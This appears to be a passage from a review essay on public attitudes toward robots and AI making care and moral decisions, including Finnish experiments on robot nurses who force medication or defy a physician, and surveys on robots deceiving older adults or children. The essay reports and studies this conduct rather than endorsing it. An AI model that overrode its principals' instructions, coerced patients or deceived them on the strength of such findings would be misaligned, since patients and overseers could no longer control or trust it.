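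Two-thirds of the interviewees held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. When they imagined a human nurse instead, about half held the nurse responsible, though they still gave the doctor much of the responsibility. They heard only the version in which the robot used force, so the interviews can't show what they would have thought of a robot that backed down.

### Four experiments on forced medication

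The experiments used a similar story, set in a Finnish hospital in 2035. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses to take medicine, and the chief physician has told the nurse that the patient must have it. The nurse knows that the medicine isn't strictly necessary. In some versions the nurse is an experienced 35-year-old human, and in others an advanced robot. The nurse either forces the patient to take the medicine or disobeys the physician and accepts the patient's refusal.

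Each participant read one version and rated ten statements, for example that the nurse's actions were "morally right" or "inhumane". The researchers averaged the ratings into an approval score from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, at a public library in Espoo, the robot scored 0.97 points lower than the human for using force. When the nurse left the patient alone, participants judged the robot and the human about equally. The three later experiments each added one more factor to the story:

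| Added factor | Participants analysed | How much lower the robot scored than the human for using force | Size of the asymmetry (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Nurse's competence | 981 | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent | 0.02 |
| Patient's fate the next day | 267 | 0.56 if the patient lives, 0.70 if the patient dies | 0.03 |
| Human or AI physician | 500 | about 0.7 | 0.06 |

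The last column shows how much the gap in approval between robot and human nurses depends on the nurse's decision. A value of 0.04 means that this dependence accounts for about 4% of the variation in approval that the other factors leave unexplained. These effects are small to medium by the usual conventions. The decision itself had a larger effect in every experiment, with values from 0.03 to 0.17. People therefore care more about whether a nurse uses force than about whether the nurse is a robot.

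The paper reports a gap of 1.44 points for the last experiment, but given the test statistic reported with it, a gap that large would mean answers were about twice as spread out as in the other experiments. The figure is probably the sum of the gaps under the human and the AI physician, so the table gives half of it. The abstract also gives a total of 2,150 participants, but the four samples add up to 2,103 people recruited and 1,883 analysed.

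### Incompetence, bad luck and an automated chain of command

The second experiment, which took place online, tested whether participants condemned the robot because they assumed it was bad at its job. Half of them read that colleagues praised the nurse's precision, and the other half read that the nurse kept making mistakes. Participants rated the robot lower than the human for using force in both cases, so an assumption of general incompetence can't explain the gap. They may still have doubted the robot's judgement, since a nurse can give injections precisely but be bad at telling when to respect a refusal.

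People usually accept a refusal to use force from either nurse, but this experiment also found an exception. An incompetent human nurse scored 0.35 points higher for forcing the medicine on the patient than for defying the physician. Participants may have felt that someone who makes constant mistakes should do as the doctor says. The robot's scores showed no such reversal, and an incompetent robot that defied the order got more approval than an incompetent human who did.

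A further experiment with 403 people, recruited through Finnish student unions, found a similar reversal for a human nurse described as unpopular, sometimes late and unwilling to work overtime. The unpopular robot was described as having batteries that needed constant recharging. This description made little difference to how people judged the robot, which is not very surprising because the flaw is hardly comparable to the nurse's.

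The third experiment examined moral luck, the tendency to judge a decision by what happens afterwards, even if the decision didn't cause it. Some participants read that the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, and others that the patient's health was unchanged. Participants approved less of the decision when the patient died, whether the nurse was a human or a robot. But even when the patient lived, they approved less of the robot using force than of the human doing so, so imagining a worse outcome for the robot's patient can't fully explain the difference.

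No version of the story described a patient who recovered because of the medicine. The patient could also do without it, so there was little reason to use force. People might be more lenient towards a robot that forces an antidote on someone who would otherwise die within the hour.

In the last experiment, the physician who gave the order was either a human or an AI. Participants did not rate a robot nurse especially badly for using force under an AI physician, which suggests that they did not object mainly to the absence of a human in the chain of command. They approved more of defying the AI physician than of defying the human one, and most of all when the nurse who defied the AI was a robot.

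In the missile experiments by Malle and colleagues, people blamed a human pilot more than a machine for cancelling an approved strike. Here, a competent human nurse got about as much approval as a robot for defying a doctor. People may think a doctor's authority ends when a patient refuses, while a commander's authority over a pilot has no similar limit.

### Do people want robots that disobey?

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of a principle such as personal autonomy. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that people dislike force and dislike it more from a machine. The experiments can't separate the two explanations because, in every version, the nurse who respected the patient's wishes also disobeyed the physician. Researchers could add a version in which the physician tells the nurse to leave the patient alone. If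 participants rated a robot that obeyed this order as highly as one that defied an order to use force, they would be judging what happened to the patient rather than whether the robot disobeyed.

The wording may also account for some of the gap. In the Finnish library experiments, the human nurse "decides" and draws on her experience, while the robot "calculates" and draws on its database. Describing the decision to hold someone down as a calculation makes the robot sound chilling even before it acts.

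The ratings don't measure permissibility either. Each participant read only one version, so the researchers caution that people might answer differently if asked directly what the robot should do.

### Milder ways to overcome a refusal

A care robot has many options between giving in to a patient and using force. In a survey published in 2020, Vanderelst and Willems asked Americans which of twelve actions a care robot may take when its patient, Annie, refuses medicine that would prevent an illness. Six of the actions concerned her privacy and ranged from doing nothing to texting her doctor or a group of people she hadn't chosen. The other six concerned her autonomy. The robot could accept her decision, ask again, refuse her other orders, cut off her television and internet, block the doorway, or restrain her and give her the medicine by force.

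The researchers varied the illness, using eight that ranged from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. They ranked these by disability weight, a standard measure on which 0 means full health and 1 is equivalent to death. They analysed the answers of 223 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks.

People allowed the robot to do more as the illness got worse, as the regression (a line fitted to the answers) shows:

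| Type of action | Share considered permissible for the mildest illness (weight 0.003) | Share for the most severe illness (weight 0.778) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions affecting autonomy | 32% | 43% |
| Actions affecting privacy | 45% | 67% |

As the risk to Annie became more severe, people's willingness to let the robot tell someone about her refusal seems to have increased more than their willingness to let it pressure her, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The averages probably understate how much more intervention people allowed, because both lists include an option to do nothing, which respondents agreed was unacceptable when Annie risked acute schizophrenia.

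Respondents agreed that the robot may ask Annie again and may never restrain her, whatever the illness. For the four mildest illnesses, they also tended to rule out cutting off her entertainment or blocking her way. They disagreed about such pressure when she risked severe Parkinson's disease, severe depression or acute schizophrenia, but agreed that in those three cases the robot may record her refusal and inform her doctor or someone she trusts. Telling a doctor reduces her privacy but lets a human decide what to do next.

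Severity may not be the only reason for these answers. Depression and schizophrenia can affect a person's judgement, so some respondents may have given Annie's refusal less weight, even though she refuses before the illness begins, when her mind may be clear. None of the illnesses was fatal, and respondents might accept restraint if Annie would otherwise die. The survey also had no human carer for comparison, so respondents might have objected just as strongly to a nurse who blocked the doorway.

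The researchers wanted to find out whether a survey could supply rules for a real robot. For about half of the combinations of action and illness, at least three-quarters of respondents gave the same answer. For the rest, a developer would have to choose an answer or let users adjust the robot.

### Who owns the robot?

A robot can also override someone by not doing what they ask. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, about two patients who can't manage on their own. Emma, 68, is an alcoholic who orders her robot to fetch a drink, although her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. Jack, 42, is severely obese and partly paralysed after a stroke. His doctor has advised a healthy diet, but he orders his robot to bring junk food.

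In more than three-quarters of the 325 responses, people said the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owns it. Fewer than half said so if someone else owns it. Of those who thought a patient's own robot should always obey, almost half switched to "never" when the robot belonged to someone else. But people were evenly split when asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision.

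Some respondents may not have noticed that they were applying a rule they would reject in principle. Ownership may also have suggested to them what the robot was for and who would share the blame for harm. A robot from the hospital presumably has a medical purpose, and whoever sends it home with Emma may share the blame if she drinks herself to death. If she bought it herself, it is more like a fridge, and few people would want a fridge that locks at their doctor's request. One respondent wrote that people should be able to do whatever they want with their property.

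The result is at best a clue to how people think. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision making of a care robot* invited readers to vote, so its sample was people interested enough in robots to visit the site and take the poll. They answered years before chatbots were in wide use, and the general public may not have agreed with them even then.

Emma can't fetch a drink herself, so a robot that refuses to bring her one prevents her from having it, even though refusing seems much gentler than forcing medicine on a patient. Some respondents looked for a compromise, such as a robot that refuses once or twice, in a caring tone, and then obeys.

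When a relative buys the robot, it may become part of an existing quarrel. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a review, cites a warning that robots can worsen tensions between older people and their carers. It also discusses a film in which a man called Frank resists the robot his son brings him. If the robot later refuses his orders, Frank may well think it is acting for his son.

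### Deception

A robot could also mislead a patient instead of refusing or using force. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) compares two situations in which deception might spare someone's feelings. In one, an older adult is making mistakes in a pill-sorting task and getting frustrated, and deception could keep them engaged. In the other, a child is losing at Connect Four, and the opponent could play badly on purpose or let the child break the rules.

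In January 2020, 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether deception was acceptable in each case. When the adult and the child had each made one mistake, the difference between the two cases was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). When the adult had got half the task wrong and the child had lost five games in a row, respondents were clearly stricter about deceiving the adult. That makes sense, because someone who wrongly believes their pills are in order could die. But the cases differ in the person's age as well as the risk, so we can't tell from the survey which of these mattered.

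Chen and colleagues then put similar questions to 22 ethics experts, who applied formal theories instead of giving their own opinions. With one mistake in each situation, the experts' answers differed between the two situations only under the ethics of care, which emphasises relationships and the needs of dependent people. With many mistakes, their answers also differed under utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, and were stricter about the pills under all of these theories. Social justice theory was the only one that produced no significant difference. The lay answers were therefore broadly in line with most of the theories.

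These results come from very few experts. For the ethics of care, the p-value in the milder case was 0.03125, which is what the test gives if six experts distinguished between the two situations and all leaned the same way. For Kantian ethics, the p-value was 0.0625, which corresponds to five such experts, so one more would have made the difference significant.

A robot can deceive someone without saying anything false. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose four levels of misleading humanlike design, based on how humanlike a machine is and how much agency and selfhood it appears to have. A robot could tell Annie the truth about her medicine and still manipulate her by saying it would be sad if she skipped her tablet. This is especially worrying in dementia care, the subject of the review *Social Robots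 for People Living with Dementia* (2025), because a patient may forget that the robot is a machine.

### What carers and residents want

Professional carers also seem to put the patient's right to refuse first. *Views on Using Social Robots in Professional Caregiving* (Busse, Kernebeck and colleagues, 2021) describes a workshop in Zurich in February 2020 with 88 people from Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Participants included health professionals, students, patient advocates, software developers and government representatives, so the results don't represent carers alone. Most participants wanted robots to support human carers. When they discussed care by robots alone, they called self-determination the highest value and said people should be able to refuse care at any time. They feared that a robot would restrict patients' freedom by providing standardised care they couldn't control.

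They also saw advantages. A robot might treat all patients equally, whereas a carer may have favourites. On a bad day, a patient might prefer a robot because they wouldn't have to be polite to it.

Carers can have concerns about a robot even when they think it supports a patient's autonomy. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a study of caregivers' views, participants rated robots that help patients into bed less favourably than the other types. They often thought these robots would give patients more autonomy and dignity, but also considered them especially risky. Even when a patient asks to be lifted, the robot has to get the movement right. Participants judged mobility aids more ethical, perhaps because they pictured something a patient wears and controls.

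*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) describes a case in which a robot reminds a care home resident about a therapy session and the resident refuses to go. All the groups in the study agreed that the resident's autonomy should come before care, and a relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide". But one participant put safety first in a situation where staff would not be able to find the resident afterwards.

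People also want a say over much smaller actions. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a study of robotic furniture for older people's homes, participants often wanted the furniture to ask before closing a drawer or moving. They welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or with routines such as taking medication, but otherwise preferred the furniture to wait for a request. So people may welcome unprompted help with their medication, as long as they can still refuse it.

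One way to handle these differences is to let patients decide in advance how the robot should treat them. Busse and colleagues summarise an experiment by Poulsen and Burmeister with a robot that adapts to each person's values, for instance by waiting longer before offering help to someone who cares most about autonomy. Among respondents, 82% wanted to be able to change how the robot makes decisions, and 66% would not trust it if they didn't understand how it decides. Only 50 of the 102 questionnaires were complete, so the exact figures are uncertain.

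A respondent to the alcohol poll suggested that the patient and the doctor go through the programming together. Emma could then tell her robot on a sober morning never to bring her a drink. If she orders one that evening, the robot has to go against either her earlier decision or her present one. If she can change the setting at any time, it won't protect her when she most needs it. If she can't, the robot will be overriding her, though she agreed to this earlier. None of these surveys asked people which of Emma's two decisions should count.

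## How do emotional stakes move the boundary?

"High stakes" can mean severe harm, urgency, a vulnerable patient, a close relationship or a need for comfort, and not all of these make people less willing to let a machine decide. All five can occur in one case, such as when a hospital phones a woman because her father has had a stroke and someone has to choose his treatment. He may die or never speak again, the best treatment works only in the first few hours, and he can't speak for himself. She is frightened and wants someone to talk to.

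Severity and urgency mostly concern physical harm, although they cause much of the fear. Greater severity can make people either more or less willing to let a robot decide. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, report that consumers seem less willing to rely on algorithms when more is at stake, as in diagnosing a disease. Yet the Americans who judged Annie's care robot let it do more as her illness became more serious. This may be because a serious illness is a reason to want a doctor if one is available, but a reason for the robot to act if only the robot knows that Annie has refused her medicine. Urgency makes people more willing to let a robot act when the danger is obvious, but the comments from Karlsruhe suggest that it doesn't persuade them to let a robot choose between patients.

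### Vulnerability

In their European survey, Aymerich-Franch and Gómez asked respondents how vulnerable they considered various groups and whether policymakers should promote robots that assist each group. The table shows the average answers (support is rated from 1 to 4), the correlation between the two answers, and the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in support that perceived vulnerability accounts for statistically.

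| Group | Perceived vulnerability | Support for robots | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious adults in hospital | 2.32 | 3.18 | −0.142 | 2.0% |
| Unconscious adults in hospital | 4.02 | 2.80 | −0.106 | 1.1% |
| Children in hospital | 3.82 | 2.81 | −0.172 | 3.0% |
| Older adults in hospital | 3.52 | 3.09 | −0.143 | 2.0% |
| Healthy older adults in a care centre | 2.71 | 3.19 | −0.097 | 0.9% |
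| Healthy older adults alone at home | 2.85 | 3.10 | −0.004 | 0.0% |
| Older adults with dementia in a care centre | 3.83 | 2.88 | −0.073 | 0.5% |
| Older adults with dementia in therapy | 3.83 | 2.87 | −0.083 | 0.7% |
| Children with autism in therapy | 3.85 | 2.79 | −0.180 | 3.2% |
| Children with autism at home | 3.85 | 2.74 | −0.141 | 2.0% |

Even the strongest correlation leaves almost 97% of the variation unexplained. If one respondent rated children with autism one point more vulnerable than another did, their support for using robots with these children would typically be only about 0.17 points lower. The weakest correlation reported as significant, −0.073, is less certain than the paper states. With 1,092 respondents, an ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.016, not below 0.01 as reported.

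These correlations compare respondents who disagree about how vulnerable one group is. The pattern is much clearer when the groups themselves are compared, with a correlation of about −0.91 across the ten pairs of averages in the table. People support robots less for the groups that most of them consider vulnerable, but average support falls only from 3.19 to 2.74. That drop is smaller than the 0.72-point difference in support between a robot that assists a receptionist and one that replaces the receptionist. The groups also differ in ways other than vulnerability. An unconscious patient can't talk to a robot whose main use is talking, and some respondents may have thought that a child in hospital needs a parent or a nurse for company.

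Vulnerability probably makes people slightly more cautious, but the survey doesn't justify a rule that keeps robots away from vulnerable people. It also doesn't show whether people would let a robot decide for them, because the question was about robots that assist. For healthy older people living alone, vulnerability made no difference. A fall is more dangerous when nobody is nearby, which is a reason both to worry about a robot's mistakes and to want the robot there.

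### Closeness

People may follow different principles when a decision involves someone's friends or family. In *When I Choose for You*, Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska (2025) had 20 people in Italy make moral decisions for a research assistant sitting beside them. Participants read 42 dilemmas, each followed by an on-screen question, "What should I do?", presented as if the assistant were asking. They then chose between following a moral rule and aiming for the best outcome. In one dilemma, they chose whether to lie to a dying patient who asks if their condition is improving or tell the truth.

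Humans made every decision in this experiment for another human. The researchers plan to replace the assistant with a robot later, and expect people to choose the best outcome more often when deciding for the robot.

Participants followed rules more often in dilemmas about personal relationships than in dilemmas that set truth against compassion. In Wiedemann and colleagues' statistical model, a typical participant chose the rule about 95% of the time in the relationship dilemmas and about 53% of the time in the truth dilemmas. The estimate of this difference is very imprecise, and the odds of choosing the rule could be anywhere from about 1.2 to about 230 times as high in the relationship dilemmas. Participants took about 44% longer to answer life-and-death dilemmas than truth dilemmas, but didn't reliably favour either kind of answer. The researchers compared six types of dilemma with the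 truth dilemmas, and neither the relationship result (p = 0.037) nor the response-time result (p = 0.028) would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for six comparisons.

Even if both results hold up, they don't show that people would exclude robots from decisions about relationships. Someone who thinks you must never betray a friend might let a robot apply that rule, since software is good at following rules, or might refuse because they think only someone who has had a friend can tell what counts as betrayal. Slower answers to life-and-death dilemmas don't settle the question either, because a person who finds a choice agonising may want to keep it or may be glad to hand it over.

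In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) had people judge messages about a birth or a terminal illness, supposedly written by a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. People valued messages more if they came from someone emotionally close, and less if they came from a machine or a distant source. The florist is human but not emotionally close, so part of what people miss in a machine's message may be that the sender doesn't know them, which is also true of a doctor they have never met.

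### Jobs that need thinking and jobs that need feeling

In *Botsourcing and Outsourcing*, Waytz and Norton (2014) tested whether Americans object more to robots in jobs that require feeling. They first asked 103 people who did paid online tasks how comfortable they would be if robots took over some of those tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, comfort averaged 3.17 for tasks that involve thinking and 2.57 for tasks that involve feeling. Both averages are below the midpoint, which isn't surprising, since the participants were asked about losing their own work.

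Another of their experiments is more informative because it kept the jobs the same. They described six jobs, including heart surgeon, maths teacher and accountant, to 54 people. Half read that a heart surgeon's job requires feeling, and the other half read that it requires thinking. The descriptions of the other jobs varied in the same way, so everyone read about three jobs of each kind. Comfort with robots replacing humans averaged 4.01 when the description stressed thinking and 3.34 when it stressed feeling. The statistical analysis suggests that people were less comfortable because they thought the job required more emotion.

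Castelo and colleagues found a similar pattern with algorithms in six experiments with more than 56,000 people in total. In one, they ran online advertisements for advice from a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the human's advertisement and 1.6% on the algorithm's. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. Clicking takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to following the advice, but it is actual behaviour rather than a stated intention.

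The researchers also changed how much people relied on an algorithm that predicted a stock index by describing the same task differently. Reliance averaged 0.41 on their measure when they told participants that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and 0.22 when they said that feelings and intuition drive prices. Among participants who had first read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.36, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

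Whether a task seems to "need feeling" depends partly on how it is described. A hospital could present triage as a comparison of blood pressures and test results, or as a choice about whose mother has to wait in pain. Both descriptions would be true, but patients would probably accept a robot more readily after hearing the first. Castelo and colleagues recommend this kind of reframing to marketers to increase trust in algorithms. In a hospital, it would be a questionable way to get consent because the decision itself would be no easier.

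### Robots that understand feelings but don't have them

The 271 people Nääs and colleagues surveyed in Sweden mostly didn't want robots to have feelings. We might expect the opposite if people keep emotional jobs for humans because machines can't feel. For five of the six types of robot, the average score for wanting it to have feelings was between 24.9 and 28.6 out of 100. The average for the companion robot, which is meant to be a friend, was higher at 41.6 but still below the middle of the scale.

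These averages combine six abilities: feeling happiness, pleasure, pain and panic, loving specific people, and having intense urges. Hardly anyone would want a surgical robot that panics, so a low average doesn't prove that people want a cold one. Empathy wasn't on the list, but it came up in the comments. In 46 of the 84 usable comments, people preferred robots without feelings, often because they wanted robots to be objective or found the idea of robots having feelings frightening. In seven comments, people asked for a robot that understands human feelings without having any. One of them wanted a surgical robot to understand, and take into account, that pain affects people differently and that some procedures cause more of it than others.

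Some people had a moral reason to avoid robots with feelings. One compared owning such a robot to owning a slave, and another didn't want a cleaning robot to suffer. For them, a robot that really felt something for its patient would be a second being to worry about.

### Comfort from a machine

Comfort is different because the other person's feelings may be part of what the patient wants. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described emotional situations from their lives and received AI-written replies labelled as coming from a human or from AI. They found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This makes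 sense because a reply such as "I feel your pain" describes the writer's own feelings, and is probably false if a chatbot wrote it.

A different team with a confusingly similar name, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, varied both the label and the real author. Their 1,454 American participants imagined that they had asked a medical question on an online forum and rated one reply. The table gives the average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5:

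| Who wrote the reply | Participants thought a doctor wrote it | Participants thought a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Labeling a reply as a chatbot's lowered its ratings by 0.25 to 0.35 points, but replies that a chatbot had actually written scored about a point higher than doctors' replies. When the labels were accurate, the chatbot's replies still scored 0.72 points higher. Trust followed the same pattern. However, the doctors were busy and typing answers on a forum, and their replies sounded far more rushed. A doctor at a bedside might do much better.

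The size of the label's effect is also uncertain because the people who remained in the study may not be typical. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded those who failed their checks, including anyone who couldn't identify the reply's supposed author. That left 978 people who had read the doctor label but only 476 who had read the chatbot label. Since the researchers assigned the labels at random, many people probably missed or disbelieved the chatbot label.

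Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found less evidence of a penalty for AI. Participants judged advice to a friend facing a break-up. In the first experiment, with 641 people, labelling the advice as AI made no significant difference. In the second, with 500 people and more conspicuous labels, advice labelled as AI scored lower for overall quality (3.60 against 3.91) and for seeming to share the friend's feelings (3.08 against 3.41). The label had no significant effect on whether the author seemed to understand the friend or care.

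This counter-evidence is fairly weak. Festor and colleagues counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.01. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the label's effects on perceived understanding and care in the second experiment, and on overall quality in the first, would also have been significant. Nearly a third of participants in the first experiment also couldn't recall their instructions. The penalty for AI is probably real but small, and people may hardly apply it unless something reminds them that an AI is talking.

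People also tend to choose a human when they can. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports three experiments with 543 people, who imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI", and read a reply that really came from that source. They chose the human 57 to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and by about 0.2 in the third, where the human replies were better and some came from trained crisis responders.

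With a preference of around 60%, these participants still accepted the machine's comfort about four times in ten. But nothing bad had really happened to them, and they could choose again a minute later. The choice also gave the machine no authority over anyone, so people who let a chatbot console them haven't agreed that it may decide whether their father gets a bed.

### Why does feeling count for so little on a waiting list?

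The British waiting-list study seems to contradict much of this. Star ratings for emotional experience made little difference there, although about a third of the people the researchers first asked had said clinicians were better than a program at empathy or compassion.

The researchers found no reliable difference in how much the emotional stars counted when human staff ran the centre instead of a program. If participants had ignored those stars because they didn't believe a program could have feelings, the stars should have counted for more with human staff.

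A better explanation is that "empathy" covers both understanding feelings and having them. The emotional stars were for having feelings, while the ability to listen and explain was part of a separate quality that counted for more. The Swedish comments fit this distinction. People may want whoever ranks patients to understand that a patient is terrified, but not want the ranking to depend on how anyone feels about her.

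A nurse's feelings may even be a disadvantage when patients compete. A nurse moved by one man's tears may let him go ahead of a quieter patient who is sicker. With a single patient, nobody else loses if she gives in. Some of the Finnish care home residents valued human nurses because a patient could appeal to their sympathy. If this is right, people should care more about a machine's lack of feeling when it forces medicine on someone than when it decides who is treated first, though nobody has compared the two directly.

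Another possibility is that emotion matters for how someone delivers a decision, but not for how they rank the patients. Participants in the waiting-list study only had to think about the ranking, since no one in the scenario told a patient how long she would have to wait. The low European ratings for robots that offer a comforting touch or motivational conversation fit this explanation, because those robots make no decisions. But the size of the penalties doesn't fit so well. Participants rated the waiting-list program 0.31 points lower on a five-point scale because it was a machine, and the chatbot label lowered ratings of a medical reply by about the same amount. If people objected to machines mainly as comforters, the second penalty should be clearly larger. The comparison is rough because one group rated whether a decision-maker was appropriate and the other rated how empathic a message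 was.

Delivery also can't explain why some visitors in Karlsruhe rejected the robot's authority over life and death, because the poster asked who should decide and nobody had to break the news. These visitors may have objected to something other than the robot's lack of feeling, or feeling may matter more for a life-and-death choice than for a physiotherapy appointment. The waiting-list study can't rule this out because no lives were at stake in it.

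A vignette experiment could test the decision and its delivery separately by varying whether a robot or a doctor chooses who gets the last ventilator, and whether a robot or a doctor tells the family. If people object only to the delivery, they should accept the robot's choice when a doctor breaks the news. In practice, the two are hard to separate because the family will probably first ask why the other patient got the ventilator, and a kind doctor who didn't make the decision may not be able to answer.

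## Why do people object to machines making moral decisions?

A family might object for several reasons to a robot choosing who gets the last ventilator. They may believe that a machine can't think or feel well enough to make the choice. They may expect it to overlook what is unusual about their father, or to weigh lives without compassion. Or they may want the decision to come from someone who has to answer for it. These reasons call for different remedies. More accurate software might reassure a family that fears mistakes, but not one that believes only a human has the right to choose.

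### Machines and minds

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) tested whether people object because machines seem to lack a complete mind. They define a complete mind as having both agency (the ability to think, plan and communicate) and experience (the ability to feel emotions and sensations such as fear and pain). They recruited Americans and Canadians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, several years before chatbots came into wide use. In all nine studies, the machine was a computer system rather than a robot.

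In Study 1, participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions and that, in a new car, either a human driver or an autonomous program would make them. They rated whether it was appropriate for the driver or program to make these decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from doing so. On a combined scale from 1 to 5, permissibility averaged 4.33 for the driver and 2.80 for the program. A randomly chosen participant who read about the driver would give a higher rating than one who read about the program roughly 87 times in 100. But the program's average was just below the neutral point of 3, so the gap comes more from strong approval of human drivers than from strong rejection of the program.

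Studies 2 to 6 used the same scale for other decisions:

| Study and decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: driving | None given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| 2: parole | None given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| 3: surgery | The patient dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| 4: missile strike | Four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| 4, repeated without describing anyone's feelings | Four children die | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 |
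| 5: missile strike | Success or failure | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| 6: surgery | The patient recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |

The parole comparison was uneven. It set a supercomputer that government agencies use for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making" against a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. Participants may have preferred the committee for its expertise or because it represents the public.

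The two surgery studies are the most relevant to hospitals. In both, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who is stable but will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him. Time is short and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. Jason dies in Study 3 and regains control of his body in Study 6.

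People still preferred the doctor when the machine, HealthComp, made a decision that turned out well. Bigman and Gray conclude that the aversion doesn't come from expecting machines to decide badly, but this goes a little too far. Participants rated whether HealthComp should make such decisions, and one success is weak evidence of how it would do with the next child, so someone who fears machine errors could still reasonably say no.

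The outcome also influenced the answers, although whether someone may make a decision shouldn't depend on how it turns out. In Study 5, where only the outcome and the decision-maker varied, the average permissibility rating was 3.08 after a successful strike and 2.37 after a failed one. So a scale designed to measure permission also partly measures how pleased people are with the result.

### Does a lack of mind explain the objection?

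Participants also rated each decider's ability to think (agency) and feel (experience). In Study 3, Dr Jones scored 4.10 for agency and 3.96 for experience, while HealthComp scored 2.31 and 1.12. Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in permissibility remained after allowing for these ratings. No reliable gap remained in Study 3 or Study 6. Both agency and experience seemed to contribute to the gap in Study 3, but only agency made a reliable contribution in Study 6.

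This doesn't prove that the lack of a mind causes the objection. The researchers could randomly assign people to read about a doctor or a machine, but they couldn't control how much of a mind each person saw in it. Doctors also differ from computers in training, legal standing and familiarity, and people who care about these things may give a machine low ratings for both mind and permissibility. The objection could also affect how people rate the machine's mind. Someone who has just said that a machine shouldn't decide may play down its abilities to justify that answer, and in Studies 3 to 6 the questions about permission seem to have come first.

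Another weakness in the case for experience is that nearly everyone gave HealthComp the lowest possible rating for feeling, so the analysis can hardly separate the effect of its perceived inability to feel from the effect of its being a machine. In Study 3, feeling could plausibly account for anywhere from almost none of the gap to more than all of it.

A better test varies only the decision-maker's mind. Bigman and Gray did this with a human officer, Colonel Jones, who decides on a risky missile strike. The 485 participants read that he was high or low in agency and high or low in experience (the capacity to feel). Permissibility averaged 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low agency, and 3.24 with high experience and 2.76 with low experience. This is good evidence that perceived mind affects which humans people will allow to decide. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a lack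 of feelings is alarming in an officer but normal in a computer.

Study 8 tested whether people would object less if HealthComp seemed to have feelings. Half of the 240 participants heard it say in a flat computer voice that it had no emotions, and half heard it say in an expressive voice that it did. Permissibility averaged 2.29 for the unfeeling version and 2.43 for the feeling one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

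The expressive voice raised HealthComp's rating for experience only from 1.14 to 1.95, still far below any doctor's. In Study 3, each extra point of perceived experience went with about 0.26 points of extra permissibility. At that rate, the voice should have added only about 0.21 points. It added 0.14, and the study was too small to distinguish either figure from zero. Study 8 therefore doesn't refute the idea that feeling matters, but it leaves the idea without experimental support in the case of machines.

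The expressive voice may also have had a drawback. According to the mediation analysis, HealthComp gained about 0.56 points because it seemed better at thinking and feeling, and lost about 0.42 for some other reason. Bigman and Gray suspect that people find machines with feelings eerie. Some participants may instead have thought HealthComp was lying.

A robot's backstory might do more than its voice to convince people that it understands morality. In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human Transgressors* (Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues, 2025), 720 people learned about the abilities of a robot or a human and then watched a video of that robot or human pushing someone over. People credited robots with more moral knowledge if the backstory described emotions. But someone can believe that a robot knows right from wrong and still not want it to make moral decisions.

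There is stronger evidence that people's objections depend on machines' perceived ability to think than on their perceived ability to feel. Only agency, the ability to think, had a reliable effect in Study 6, and the British waiting-list study showed the same pattern.

### What is particular about a person

Some people may trust a machine's reasoning in general but doubt that it would understand their own case. Longoni and colleagues called this worry uniqueness neglect in experiments published in 2019. Summarizing this finding, Bonnefon and colleagues write that patients prefer human doctors because they expect AI to understand their individual characteristics and circumstances poorly. The patients don't examine how well human doctors understand them. People also complain that they can't follow how medical AI reaches its recommendations, but they overestimate how well they understand their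 doctor's reasoning.

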